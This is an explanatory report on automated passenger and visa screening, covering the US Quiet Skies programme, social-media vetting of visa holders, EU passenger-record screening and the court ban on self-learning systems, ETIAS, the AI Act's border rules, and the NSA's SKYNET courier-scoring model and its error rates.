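Noem also accused the previous administration of using Quiet Skies against its opponents and in favour of its allies. According to *DHS Ends Quiet Skies Travel Surveillance Program*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, her department's main example of favouritism was William Shaheen, the husband of a Democratic senator, who got a blanket exemption after the senator lobbied for one. If he was harmless, the exemption corrected a false positive, but it was unfair to other harmless passengers who had no senator to lobby for them.

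Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, published the most detailed accusations later in 2025. According to the committee's *Flash Report*, marshals watched Tulsi Gabbard on at least five flights in 2024, beginning the day after she publicly criticised Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Gabbard, a former congresswoman, had become Director of National Intelligence by the time of the report. Three Republican lawmakers matched Quiet Skies or Silent Partner rules soon after political activity such as opposing the Biden administration.

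Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, accused Noem of lying when she called the programme politicised (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025). TSA had long maintained that flags were based on travel patterns and intelligence. Under such rules, a politician can match a rule after a foreign trip without any official having chosen them.

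The timing is weak evidence of political targeting. Republican lawmakers opposed the Biden administration most weeks, so almost any flag on one of them would have come soon after some political act. Gabbard's case is more suggestive because the gap was a single day, but she too was a frequent critic. It would be more useful to know which rule each person matched, which trip triggered it and how many Democratic lawmakers matched the same rules, but Paul's committee included none of this in its release.

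Another of the committee's findings does more to weaken the claim that the rules are neutral. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, TSA issued a directive that let officials put people on a watchlist solely for suspected travel to Washington. The directive's criterion was travel, but most of the people it was likely to catch had come for a political rally. The committee also reported that at least two dozen Americans went on watchlists for protesting against mask mandates or taking off a mask on a plane.

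In the worst individual case, which did not come from a travel rule, the FBI put an air marshal's wife on the terrorist watchlist over the events of 6 January, although no evidence ever tied her to unlawful activity that day. For two years marshals followed her on domestic flights, sometimes reporting her movements minute by minute. She came off the list only when the FBI closed the case as one of mistaken identity. The marshals' surveillance did not correct the error, presumably because their job was to report what she did, not to ask whether she was the right woman.

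### What survives

Ending Quiet Skies removed one use of the rules. Bielby (2025) reported in *DHS terminates Quiet Skies watchlist program* that TSA still vets passengers for threats to aviation. People on the Selectee List still get extra screening, and CBP still runs its Automated Targeting System, which has access to TSA's passenger data. There is no public list of the rules in force, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include any Silent Partner rules.

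CBP now uses the system for more than border inspections. In a federal lawsuit over the surveillance of protesters, the *Complaint* (2026), dated July 2026, covers CBP's use of the system in its trusted-traveller programmes, which give approved people faster screening.

### Scanning visa holders' social media

Since 2025 the government has also searched people's online posts for reasons to refuse or revoke visas. In March 2025 the State Department ordered social media checks on some student and exchange applicants. By June it was checking all of them and telling them to make their profiles public. It added skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families in December, and further visa categories in March 2026. In a cable about applicants linked to Harvard, the department told consular officers to consider whether a private account or no online presence was a sign of evasiveness.

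Three unions, the United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers, sued in October 2025. They describe the software in UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026):

| Tool | What its maker or the government says it does |
| --- | --- |
| SocialNet | Searches more than 100 social networking sites for a person's activity |
| ONYX | Collects posts continuously, tracks shifts in "sentiment and emotion" and detects phrases, logos and images to rate a person's "risk" |
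| Babel X | Searches social media, message boards and the dark web, and keeps watching after the first search |
| Skopenow | Compiles a report on a person, picking out posts by keyword and behaviour from images |
| Dataminr | Monitors social media and news for events |

ONYX's risk level is the closest thing here to a score. But most of these descriptions come from marketing material, and the contracts the unions cite prove that agencies bought the tools, not that officials rely on the ratings. The main reason to think software does much of the checking is the number of people involved. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards and work permits, completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. Under a plan approved in February 2026, it expects to collect account names from about 3.5 million people a year, or 277 for every check it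 made in 2025.

The government disputes much of this. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York denied that any single programme exists and said that separate agencies use different technologies for different purposes. The unions had alleged that the State Department scans the posts of all 55 million visa holders. The government's lawyers answered that "continuous vetting" does not mean reading everyone's social media, and argued that the department would be unlikely to have announced checks on H-1B applicants in December if it had already been checking everybody. They also noted that the unions had identified no one to whom USCIS had denied a benefit because of its social media vetting.

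They also said that no surveillance technology or screening programme had picked out the permanent residents in the case, such as the Columbia activist Mahmoud Khalil. If so, the best-known arrests show how officials responded to speech they disliked once they had a name, but not how well software finds names.

Those cases are still relevant to the software because they show what officials are looking for. DHS analysts wrote that Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown researcher, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him. A senior official, John Armstrong, testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state" could count as support for terrorism, and that he could not remember any concrete guidance on what counts as antisemitism. Another official worried that Rümeysa Öztürk, a student, would be punished without evidence of antisemitism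 or support for terrorists. The State Department revoked her visa anyway, and an immigration judge later found that DHS had not proved its case for deporting her. If officials cannot clearly define a threat, there is no agreed standard for measuring a tool's errors.

The surveillance also harms people no one has flagged. In a UAW survey, 217 of 257 members who were not US citizens said it had changed what they did on social media. The sample probably overstates the effect, since worried members had more reason to reply, but even a much smaller share would mean many people were saying less online.

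The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the unions had suffered no injury that would let them sue and that immigration law sends such disputes to the immigration courts. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on 1 October 2026. He held that the unions may sue both for their members and for harm to themselves, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* records. He kept the case out of the immigration courts because the unions are not challenging any individual's deportation, Clough (2026) reported in *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens*.

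In a related case in July, another federal judge, James Boasberg, suspended a visa policy aimed at people who research or advocate online content moderation, finding that it probably discriminates by viewpoint, according to Tagliasacchi and Snyder (2026) in *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*. Hellerstein has not yet decided whether scanning visa holders' posts is lawful.

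## European passenger screening and the ban on self-learning systems

European Union countries screen air passengers much as US border officers do, by comparing airline booking records with lists of wanted people and with rules written by humans. Outsiders know more about the European system's errors because EU law requires national authorities to count the passengers they flag. In 2022 the EU's highest court drew on those counts when it limited the screening and ruled out self-learning systems.

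### From the booking file to the police

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) obliges member states to run this screening. It is called the PNR directive after Passenger Name Records, which US border officers also use. A record may contain the itinerary, contact and payment details, the seat, the baggage and the travel agent. Airlines send the records for every flight between the EU and another country to a national office, called a Passenger Information Unit, one or two days before departure. Denmark is the only member state outside the scheme.

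A unit may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime. Its software compares them with databases such as the Schengen Information System, which holds police alerts from across Europe, and Interpol's file of lost and stolen travel documents. It can also compare them with "pre-determined criteria", rules that describe a suspicious trip. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years, gives examples of rules that might pick out passengers who paid cash at the last minute for a route that drug smugglers use, or whose baggage doesn't suit the length of their stay. The rules come from past investigations and intelligence, so the system is rule-based.

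A person at the unit then checks every match and either discards it or passes it to the police, customs or another authority. That authority may not base a decision that significantly affects a passenger on the software's output alone.

Member states gave the Commission cases in which passenger screening worked. In one, police used a database match to prepare for the arrival of a fugitive with a six-year drug sentence, and arrested him as he got off the plane. In another, rules that one unit had written after catching other smugglers flagged a passenger unknown to the police who was carrying 4 kg of heroin.

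The passenger records are poor, though, because airlines only have to send what they have already collected, and nobody verifies it. Some records contain little more than a name and a flight. In some countries travel agencies and tour operators make up to half of all bookings, and they usually withhold customers' contact details from the airline for commercial reasons. Titles such as "Mr" get attached to surnames, which can cause an automated search to miss a match. Many records lack a date of birth, so staff cannot tell a wanted person from someone with the same name. One member state reported that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because checking them without more data was too laborious or impossible.

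### What the review figures show

The Commission's review reports the share of passengers the software flagged and the share the units passed on after checking. The bottom two rows of this table are derived from those figures.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers flagged by software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flags passed on | 16% | about 19% |
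| Flags discarded, per million passengers | 2,100 | 4,800 |

At the 2019 rate, the software flags on average one passenger on a full plane of 170 people. The reviewers forwarded about 19% of the passengers flagged that year, which was the software's precision if being forwarded counts as a correct flag.

A precision of 19% is much higher than the 0.9% in the invented example of a million travellers and 100 threats. The European system looks for a wider range of people, including drug couriers, traffickers and fugitives, so its base rate is higher, and some of its flags are matches with people the police are already looking for. The figures don't separate these database matches from matches with the criteria, so the precision of the criteria alone could be far lower than 19%, and it would almost certainly be very low for terrorism.

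The 19% is also a generous measure of precision, since a passenger whom the unit passes on is only someone the police may want to look at. If half of these people turned out to be involved in serious crime, the true precision would be about 9%. Many units can't calculate the true figure because the police often don't tell them what happened next. The European Commission heard that confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations prevented feedback, and one country's authorities believed they had no legal basis for giving it.

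Staff may have discarded some correct matches that they could not confirm without a birth date. The miss rate is unknown, as it is for the US systems. The Commission also warned that member states had not fully standardised their statistics, so a difference of a few percentage points between years probably means little.

The reviewers rejected more than four in five of the software's flags, so they were not simply approving whatever it produced. That rate is hard to reconcile with severe automation bias. The review contains no test of whether they rejected the right flags.

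In a letter about the review, the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, criticised the evidence of benefit, pointing out that the Commission had offered a small number of case studies to justify processing the data of a mass of people. In the review itself, the Commission answers this kind of criticism by saying that booking data are usually one piece of evidence among several, which makes it difficult to isolate their effect in a given case. That is true, but a unit could still count how many investigations began with a flag and how they ended.

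### The Court of Justice's limits

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered them on 21 June 2022 in case C-817/19 (CJEU, 2022).

The judges found that the directive interferes seriously with privacy because it subjects everyone who flies to continuous, untargeted surveillance, even without any reason to suspect them. They still upheld it by reading one vague provision after another narrowly, since EU judges try to interpret a law in a way that keeps it valid. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the result in its title.

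| Matter | Wording of the directive | The court's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment data | "All forms of payment information" | Only payment and billing for the air ticket |
| "General remarks" field | No clear limit | Only the listed details about children travelling alone |
| Databases | "Relevant databases" | Only databases of people or objects sought or under alert |
| Crimes | Listed offences with a maximum sentence of three years or more | Only serious crimes with at least an indirect link to air travel |
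| Flights within the EU | Member states may include all of them | All flights only during a real terrorist threat, and otherwise selected ones |
| Storage | Five years for every passenger | Six months as a general rule |

The limit on flights within the EU conflicted most directly with government practice. When the Commission wrote its review, all member states but one had told it they were collecting data on such flights. The judges held that a country may cover all of them only if it has solid grounds to believe it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. Even then, the measure must be temporary, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it. Without such a threat, the country must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports and justify the choice. According to the court's press release, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022),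 the same limit applies to other means of transport within the EU.

The former practice was to mask names and contact details after six months and keep the records for another four and a half years. In *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who campaigned against the directive, welcomed the judgment as a rejection of years-long storage for everybody. Police can still keep the records of passengers who give them objective reason for suspicion.

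The judges wrote that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people whom the software flagged turned out on review to be wrong matches. That fits 2018, when reviewers discarded 84% of flags, but slightly overstates the 2019 figure of about 81%. The judges concluded that so many false positives limit the system's usefulness but do not make it unsuitable, because it had already found some dangerous passengers. They added that its suitability depends essentially on the human review working properly.

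The screening relies heavily on its reviewers, so the court told member states to give them clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound, keep records of each review and provide enough staff. A unit must drop a match if its review finds nothing that supports a reasonable suspicion. The court did not say how many errors would be too many, and an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) criticised it for this. A member state whose reviewers discard 95% of flags therefore cannot tell from the judgment whether its screening is still lawful.

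### Why self-learning software is out

The directive lets units compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this word excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review.

The judges reasoned that artificial intelligence is opaque, so it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged someone. Human review is then pointless, because a reviewer who doesn't know the reason for a flag cannot judge whether it was a good one. Opacity also undermines the right to an effective remedy in court, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, because a passenger can hardly argue that a flag was discriminatory if nobody can say what produced it.

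The ban is connected to the court's other requirements for the criteria, because a person must be able to read the criteria to check whether they meet those requirements. The criteria must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against, and units must review them regularly to reduce false positives. They may not be based on race, religion, political opinion or several other characteristics, and a neutrally worded rule is also unlawful if it puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The court accepted the German government's suggestion that units should look at how people prepare and make a trip.

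The scope of the ban is less clear. A model trained once on the bookings of past smugglers and then frozen does not change without human intervention, so the court's wording does not obviously exclude it. The court's reasons do exclude it if the model is too complex for anyone to explain its flags. Neither the wording nor the reasons seem to exclude software that only suggests a short rule, such as a combination of route, payment method and length of stay, which an officer then reads, tests and approves. The better reading is probably that the court objected to flags that nobody can explain, and to learning because it tends to produce them. Another essay on Verfassungsblog (2023) also found the passage ambiguous and thought that it may permit machine learning for setting criteria under very strict conditions.

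Governments have a reason to test the limits of the ban on self-learning systems. In its 2020 review, the Commission argued that units need years of data on all passengers so that their software can distinguish normal travel from risky travel. Software that infers what is normal from past records is at least close to machine learning, even if a human writes the final rule.

The judgment also gives passengers a right to some explanation. The authorities don't have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must make sure that the person can understand enough about how the criteria and the programs work to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk. American travellers flagged under Quiet Skies had no comparable rights.

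However, people can exercise this right only if they know they were flagged. As Verfassungsblog noted, the ruling seems to imply that authorities must notify people whose matches survive review, but neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require it. Travellers whom customs officers stop at the airport will usually not know that software was involved.

### After the ruling

Belgium's Constitutional Court applied the answers in October 2023 and struck down parts of the Belgian law. Elsewhere, national authorities and courts must follow the narrow readings even where their statutes still have the old wording.

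The EU has not changed the text of the directive. In April 2026 the European Commission's public page, *Passenger name record (PNR)*, still listed a five-year deadline for units to delete data and did not mention the six-month rule among its safeguards. Even before the judgment, the 2020 review found that four countries had not properly written the ban on discriminatory criteria into national law, and that another four expressly allowed the use of passenger data for national security. The court later held that the directive's list of purposes is exhaustive, so general monitoring by intelligence services is not a permitted use.

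EU-wide hit rates for the years after 2019 are hard to find. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether limiting the databases and routes has achieved one of its main aims, reducing the number of innocent people the software flags.

### ETIAS, a permit for visa-free visitors

The PNR system checks people who have already booked a flight. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is meant to check visitors from visa-exempt countries before they travel. The Council of the EU defines it as an automated online system for identifying irregular migration, security or public-health risks. Americans and Britons, among others, would apply online and pay €20.

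Under Regulation 2018/1240, which created ETIAS, applicants give their identity and passport details, address, education and occupation, and answer questions about past convictions and stays in conflict zones. Software compares the answers with European and Interpol databases, a special watchlist and screening rules. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically.

A match goes to staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, who check whether the record concerns the applicant. If it does, or if doubts remain, officials in one of the member states examine the application and decide. They have to assess each case individually and may not refuse anyone automatically because of a match with the screening rules.

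The watchlist contains people whom Europol or a member state suspects of terrorism or other serious crime, and people who it has reasonable grounds to believe will commit such crimes. The second group is listed because a person predicted their behaviour, as on the US No Fly List.

Unlike the PNR criteria, the screening rules describe who applicants are, not what they have done. The system is still rule-based, since humans set the indicators. Frontex staff build the rules from "specific risk indicators", which combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and occupation. The indicators draw on statistics such as how often a particular group has overstayed or been refused entry at the border. They may not be based on race, religion or political opinion, or on sex or age alone. Applicants can't easily change their age, occupation or home city to avoid being flagged,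 as a passenger could by not paying cash for a last-minute ticket.

This is hard to reconcile with the court's ruling on passenger records. Nationality and home city can act as proxies for ethnic origin, so a neutrally worded indicator could still put one ethnic group at a disadvantage. The ruling interprets another law, and its ban on self-learning systems rests partly on the word "pre-determined" in that law. But the court based its arguments about discrimination and effective remedy on the Charter, which also applies to ETIAS.

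An applicant who is refused must be told why, and may appeal in the country that made the decision, under that country's law. A lawsuit abroad in a foreign language will rarely be worth it for someone who wants a week's holiday, so mistakes in the screening rules may seldom reach a judge.

The other safeguard is the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, an independent body with members from the EU's fundamental rights agency, its data protection authorities and Frontex's fundamental rights staff and advisers. It assesses how the processing of applications and the screening rules affect people's rights. It can see problems that no individual applicant could, such as a rule that flags one nationality ten times as often as others for no good reason. The board only advises, so Frontex can keep a rule that the board objects to.

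None of this has been tested in practice, because ETIAS is not running in December 2026. The EU first planned to start it in 2021 and has postponed it several times since. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the launch had been postponed indefinitely, and in mid-October Rowland thought a start this year unlikely in *ETIAS* (2026). According to UNIAN's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026), the Commission's page gave no date on 19 October, and the Commission promised to announce one several months before full operation, which rules out a launch this year.

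The EU has given no official reason for the delay to ETIAS. Press reports in July blamed unfinished technical work and the strain of introducing the Entry/Exit System, a biometric register that replaced passport stamps and came into full operation in April 2026. The new system caused such long queues in the summer that countries were allowed to suspend fingerprinting at their busiest crossings. According to UNIAN, applying will be voluntary for at least six months after ETIAS starts, and travellers may then make their first trip without it.

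### The AI Act's border rules

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes as "high-risk" any AI system that public authorities use to assess the risk, including the security risk, posed by a person who wants to enter or has entered the EU. Suppliers must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, reach a suitable level of accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The design must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard the output.

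These duties may not reach the systems that EU countries use now. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by humans, such as the PNR criteria and probably the ETIAS screening rules. For passenger records, the court's judgment is stricter than the Act, which would let a border authority use an opaque learned model if it met the conditions. The court bars Passenger Information Units from using self-learning models at all. The Act matters more for border software that draws on other data, such as visa files or interviews.

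The Act also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A learned score that marked an otherwise unsuspected traveller as a likely smuggler could fall under the ban, depending on whether the prediction still counts as based "solely" on profiling when an officer reviews the score.

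The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. Its duties on testing, logging and oversight don't apply to an army's targeting software, and the law of armed conflict governs that software instead. The exemption depends on the use, so if an intelligence service lends its risk model to the border police, the Act applies to the border police's use. The exemption leaves the most harmful uses outside the EU's most detailed rules on AI, and a person whom an intelligence service wrongly scores can't invoke the Act.

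The high-risk duties for border systems have not yet begun. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reported. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new date does not depend on when the standards arrive. The bans, including the one on crime prediction, have applied since 2 February 2025.

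A high-risk system that an authority puts into service before December 2027 has to meet the EU AI Act's requirements only if its design changes significantly. The 2024 version of the Act, however, required public authorities to bring these older systems into compliance by August 2030 even if the design had not changed, and it gave the EU's own large border databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030. A border agency that buys a risk model in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before it has to meet the Act's standards for accuracy or human oversight.

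## SKYNET: the NSA's search for couriers in Pakistani phone data

SKYNET was a project of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to find terrorist suspects in Pakistani phone records. Its best-known part used machine learning to produce a score, a technique that the EU's top court has restricted in passenger screening. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two sets of slides about the project, and The Intercept published them in May 2015. The more informative set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), is dated 5 June 2012 and gives error rates from a test. Intelligence agencies rarely release such figures, so people have relied on these 20 slides ever since.

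### From a few couriers to a score

The analysts had the phone numbers of a handful of couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and they wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly". A courier can lead to people in hiding. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking one, partly through phone records (The Intercept, 2015).

The analysts used metadata, which record the time of each call a phone makes or receives, the other number and the cell tower, but not what anyone says. The other set of slides, the NSA's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), describes a "new" bulk supply of call records from Pakistan's major phone companies. The courier search covered every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. Because the search did not start from known suspects' calls, a person could get a high score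 without ever phoning a suspect.

Software turned each phone's records into 80 numbers, called features. Couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones, because couriers travel more. According to The Intercept, the features covered "pattern of life, social network, and travel behavior". Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and The News International's *You’re being watched*, which retells the story from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus*, also list social media activity, but the slides mention only phone metadata. The phrase "social network", which here probably means the people someone calls, may have caused the mistake.

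The analysts' first detector averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it was to that average. It worked badly, flagging 20% of ordinary phones at a threshold that caught half of the couriers, or 43% when it used only outgoing activity. Picking phones at random to catch half of the couriers would flag about 50% of ordinary phones.

They then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that builds many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. In an invented example, the first question is whether a phone used more than 30 towers in a week, the second is whether it mostly received calls, and the tree then labels the phone "courier" or "ordinary". The software selects the questions that best separate the couriers' phones from the others in its training data. Each tree is built from a different random part of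 the data, so their errors tend to differ. The score is the fraction of trees that label the phone "courier", so a phone given that label by 80 trees out of 100 scores 0.8.

A random forest can ignore useless features and detect combinations of features, such as frequent travel by a phone that hardly ever makes a call. But an analyst who sees a score of 0.8 can't easily tell what produced it.

SKYNET also included simpler, rule-like searches. Analysts could look for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, or who often swapped handsets or switched off their phones. The second set of slides lists the courier models alongside these searches.

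### The test on seven phones

The analysts tested whether the forest could pick out a courier's phone that was not in its training data. They had seven courier phones, each identified by a phone number and a SIM card. For each one, they trained the forest on the other six and 100,000 phones drawn at random, then scored the phone they had left out. They assumed that every random phone belonged to an innocent person.

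At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, the random forest had a false positive rate of 0.18%, so it also flagged about 180 of the 100,000 random phones.

With only seven examples, the analysts looked for more. They searched the agency's reports from one office for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data cut the false positive rate to 0.008%, or about eight phones in 100,000, at the same miss rate.

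Another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added the scraped numbers. It averages one divided by each courier's position in the ranking, so it depends mostly on the couriers placed at the very top. The second forest apparently ranked the typical courier much higher but the best-placed ones a little lower. The closing slide gives the second forest's 0.008% alongside a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which is the first forest's figure.

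### Phones the NSA was already watching

The analysts also ran the forests on all 55 million phones and ranked them by score. They had no list of true couriers to check the ranking against, so they counted how many of the top phones were "tasked", meaning that the NSA was already collecting their communications.

| Method | False positive rate at 50% miss rate | Tasked phones in top 100 | Tasked phones in top 500 |
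| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 50% | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Forest trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 1 | 5 |
| Forest with scraped numbers added | 0.008% | 6 | 21 |

Six in the top 100 is 46 times what chance would produce, and the analysts took the 21 in the top 500 as a sign that they were "on the right track". Scores assigned at random would almost never do this well, so the forest had learned something from the data.

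The model may not have learned to recognise couriers, though, because the NSA watches people for many reasons. The part of the list that The Intercept could read included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Like couriers, spies and fighters travel often and are careful with their phones. The table's figure for random choice implies that roughly one phone in 800 was under NSA surveillance. If that applies to the whole pool, the NSA was watching about 70,000 Pakistani phones, and very few of those can have belonged to al-Qaeda couriers.

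The scraped numbers made the test partly circular. They came from NSA reports, which analysts write largely about people the agency already watches. The forest learned from these numbers to recognize such people, and the analysts then credited it for finding more of them. This may explain part of the rise from 5 tasked phones to 21. The analysts don't seem to have counted the training phones themselves, since the first forest was trained on seven known couriers and still had only one tasked phone in its top 100.

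The other 94 phones in the top 100 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to innocent people. The slides describe such phones as discoveries but give no evidence beyond their "interesting travel patterns".

### What the error rates mean for 55 million phones

A false positive rate of 0.18% on 55 million phones produces about 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008% produces about 4,400. Precision also depends on how many couriers there were. The slides contain no estimate, so this table uses three assumed numbers of couriers and the test's 50% miss rate.

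| Real couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because a leadership hiding from the NSA would not trust 10,000 couriers. Even 1,000 seems like a lot. With 100 couriers, the better forest flags 88 innocent phones for every courier's phone it finds.

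A precision of 1% would be indefensible as grounds for an attack, but it could be good enough for choosing which phone records to examine more closely. When an analyst searches for 100 couriers among 55 million phones, a phone picked at random has about a one in 550,000 chance of belonging to a courier. For a phone flagged by the random forest, the chance is about one in 90. Examining the flagged records could therefore be worth the effort, although the agency would be looking into the lives of thousands of innocent people.

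The slides contain no evidence that the NSA ever drew up a list of 99,000 or 4,400 suspects. Those figures are calculated from the threshold the analysts used to compare their methods. When the analysts ranked all 55 million phones, they looked at the top 100 and the top 500, where precision may have been higher.

### Why the real error rates could be worse

The test's greatest weakness is that it included only seven couriers. If the random forest missed three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 10% to 82%, even assuming the seven were a random sample of all couriers.

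The seven known courier phones were not a random sample. The NSA knew about them because something had exposed their owners, and a more careful courier might behave differently, for instance by leaving his phone at home. The slides also give the number of phones, not people. If one man used two of the seven, or if two couriers travelled together, the training data still contained a near copy of the phone set aside for testing, which made the test too easy.

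Some of the scraped numbers may not belong to couriers, because a report that contains the word "courier" may also include the number of a courier's brother or of a shopkeeper he called. The analysts also kept only the numbers with "interesting" travel, which built their own idea of a courier into the random forest's training examples.

CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* objected to the assumption that all 100,000 random phones were innocent, since any terrorists among them would train the forest to classify similar people as innocent. The objection is right in principle but makes little difference here. If there were 100 couriers among the 55 million phones, a random sample of 100,000 would have about a one in six chance of containing any. But if there were 10,000 couriers, the sample would contain about 18, more than the eight phones that the better forest flagged, and some of its supposed false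 positives could be real couriers.

A larger problem is that a sample of 100,000 can't show what happens at the top of a list of 55 million. The top 500 phones are the top 0.0009%, which is less than one phone in the sample. Pakistan has many traders, smugglers, aid workers and journalists who travel constantly and use their phones oddly. Only a few of them would be in the sample, but the full population has 550 times as many, and the ones who look most like couriers end up at the top of the list. The choice of comparison group had already affected the results. The averaging detector had error rates of 10–20% in early experiments but did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

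### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and as someone who "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. As a reporter, he had interviewed bin Laden and attended the wedding of bin Laden's son in 2001, and he regularly met militants in places where couriers also went. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2015) protested that the NSA had treated legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. Files from bin Laden's house support Zaidan's account. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies how to deal with Zaidan's questions for a documentary and insisted that Zaidan not interview the family. He also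 worried that Zaidan might be monitored without knowing it.

The random forest produces only a number, so the label "member of Al-Qa'ida" did not come from it. The slide also gives Zaidan's identification number in the database of terrorism suspects that feeds the US watchlist, so officials had apparently listed him before SKYNET scored him. The presentation gives no evidence for the listing. The listing and the high score can seem to confirm each other, but both may have resulted from the same reporting trips.

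Zaidan was almost certainly a false positive as a courier. But messengers had brought him recordings from bin Laden, including one that someone left at his office gate in 2004, so an agency looking for those messengers would have had a reason to study his contacts. That doesn't justify calling him a member of al-Qaeda or settle whether a government should spy on a reporter to find his sources.

The Muslim Brotherhood label may have had more basis than the al-Qaeda one. After Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's transitional president in August 2025, Jordan Daily described him as a former Brotherhood figure. That wouldn't make him a member of al-Qaeda, since the two groups are sworn enemies, according to CorpWatch.

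In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan pointed out that he had never hidden and that American officials could have asked him about his work. He feared that somebody might now kill him and let the United States take the blame. He left Pakistan to work from the United Arab Emirates, and later sued the US government. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence refused to explain why he was on a watchlist.

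### The claim that SKYNET killed thousands

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people", by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup. Many sites repeated the claim, and Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises it. The argument is first that the score wrongly flagged thousands of people, and second that the United States killed people because of those flags.

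The evidence for the first step is good. Ars Technica's main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes him at length. Ball said that if the NSA had tested the forest on the records used to train it, its error rates were "ridiculously optimistic".

The slides show that the analysts did hold out each courier's phone before scoring it, which partly answers him. They do not make clear whether the 100,000 random phones in the training data were also the ones used to measure false positives. If they were, the forest had already been trained to treat those phones as innocent, and the true false positive rate could be many times higher than 0.18%. The slides support the milder criticism Ball made in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*,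 that random forests are a good method but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

The second step has much less support. US drones had killed between 2,494 and 3,994 people in Pakistan by early 2016, according to a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count cited by Mic. Even the highest figure is about 4% of 99,000, so the United States wasn't attacking everyone above that threshold. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* drew a similar conclusion.

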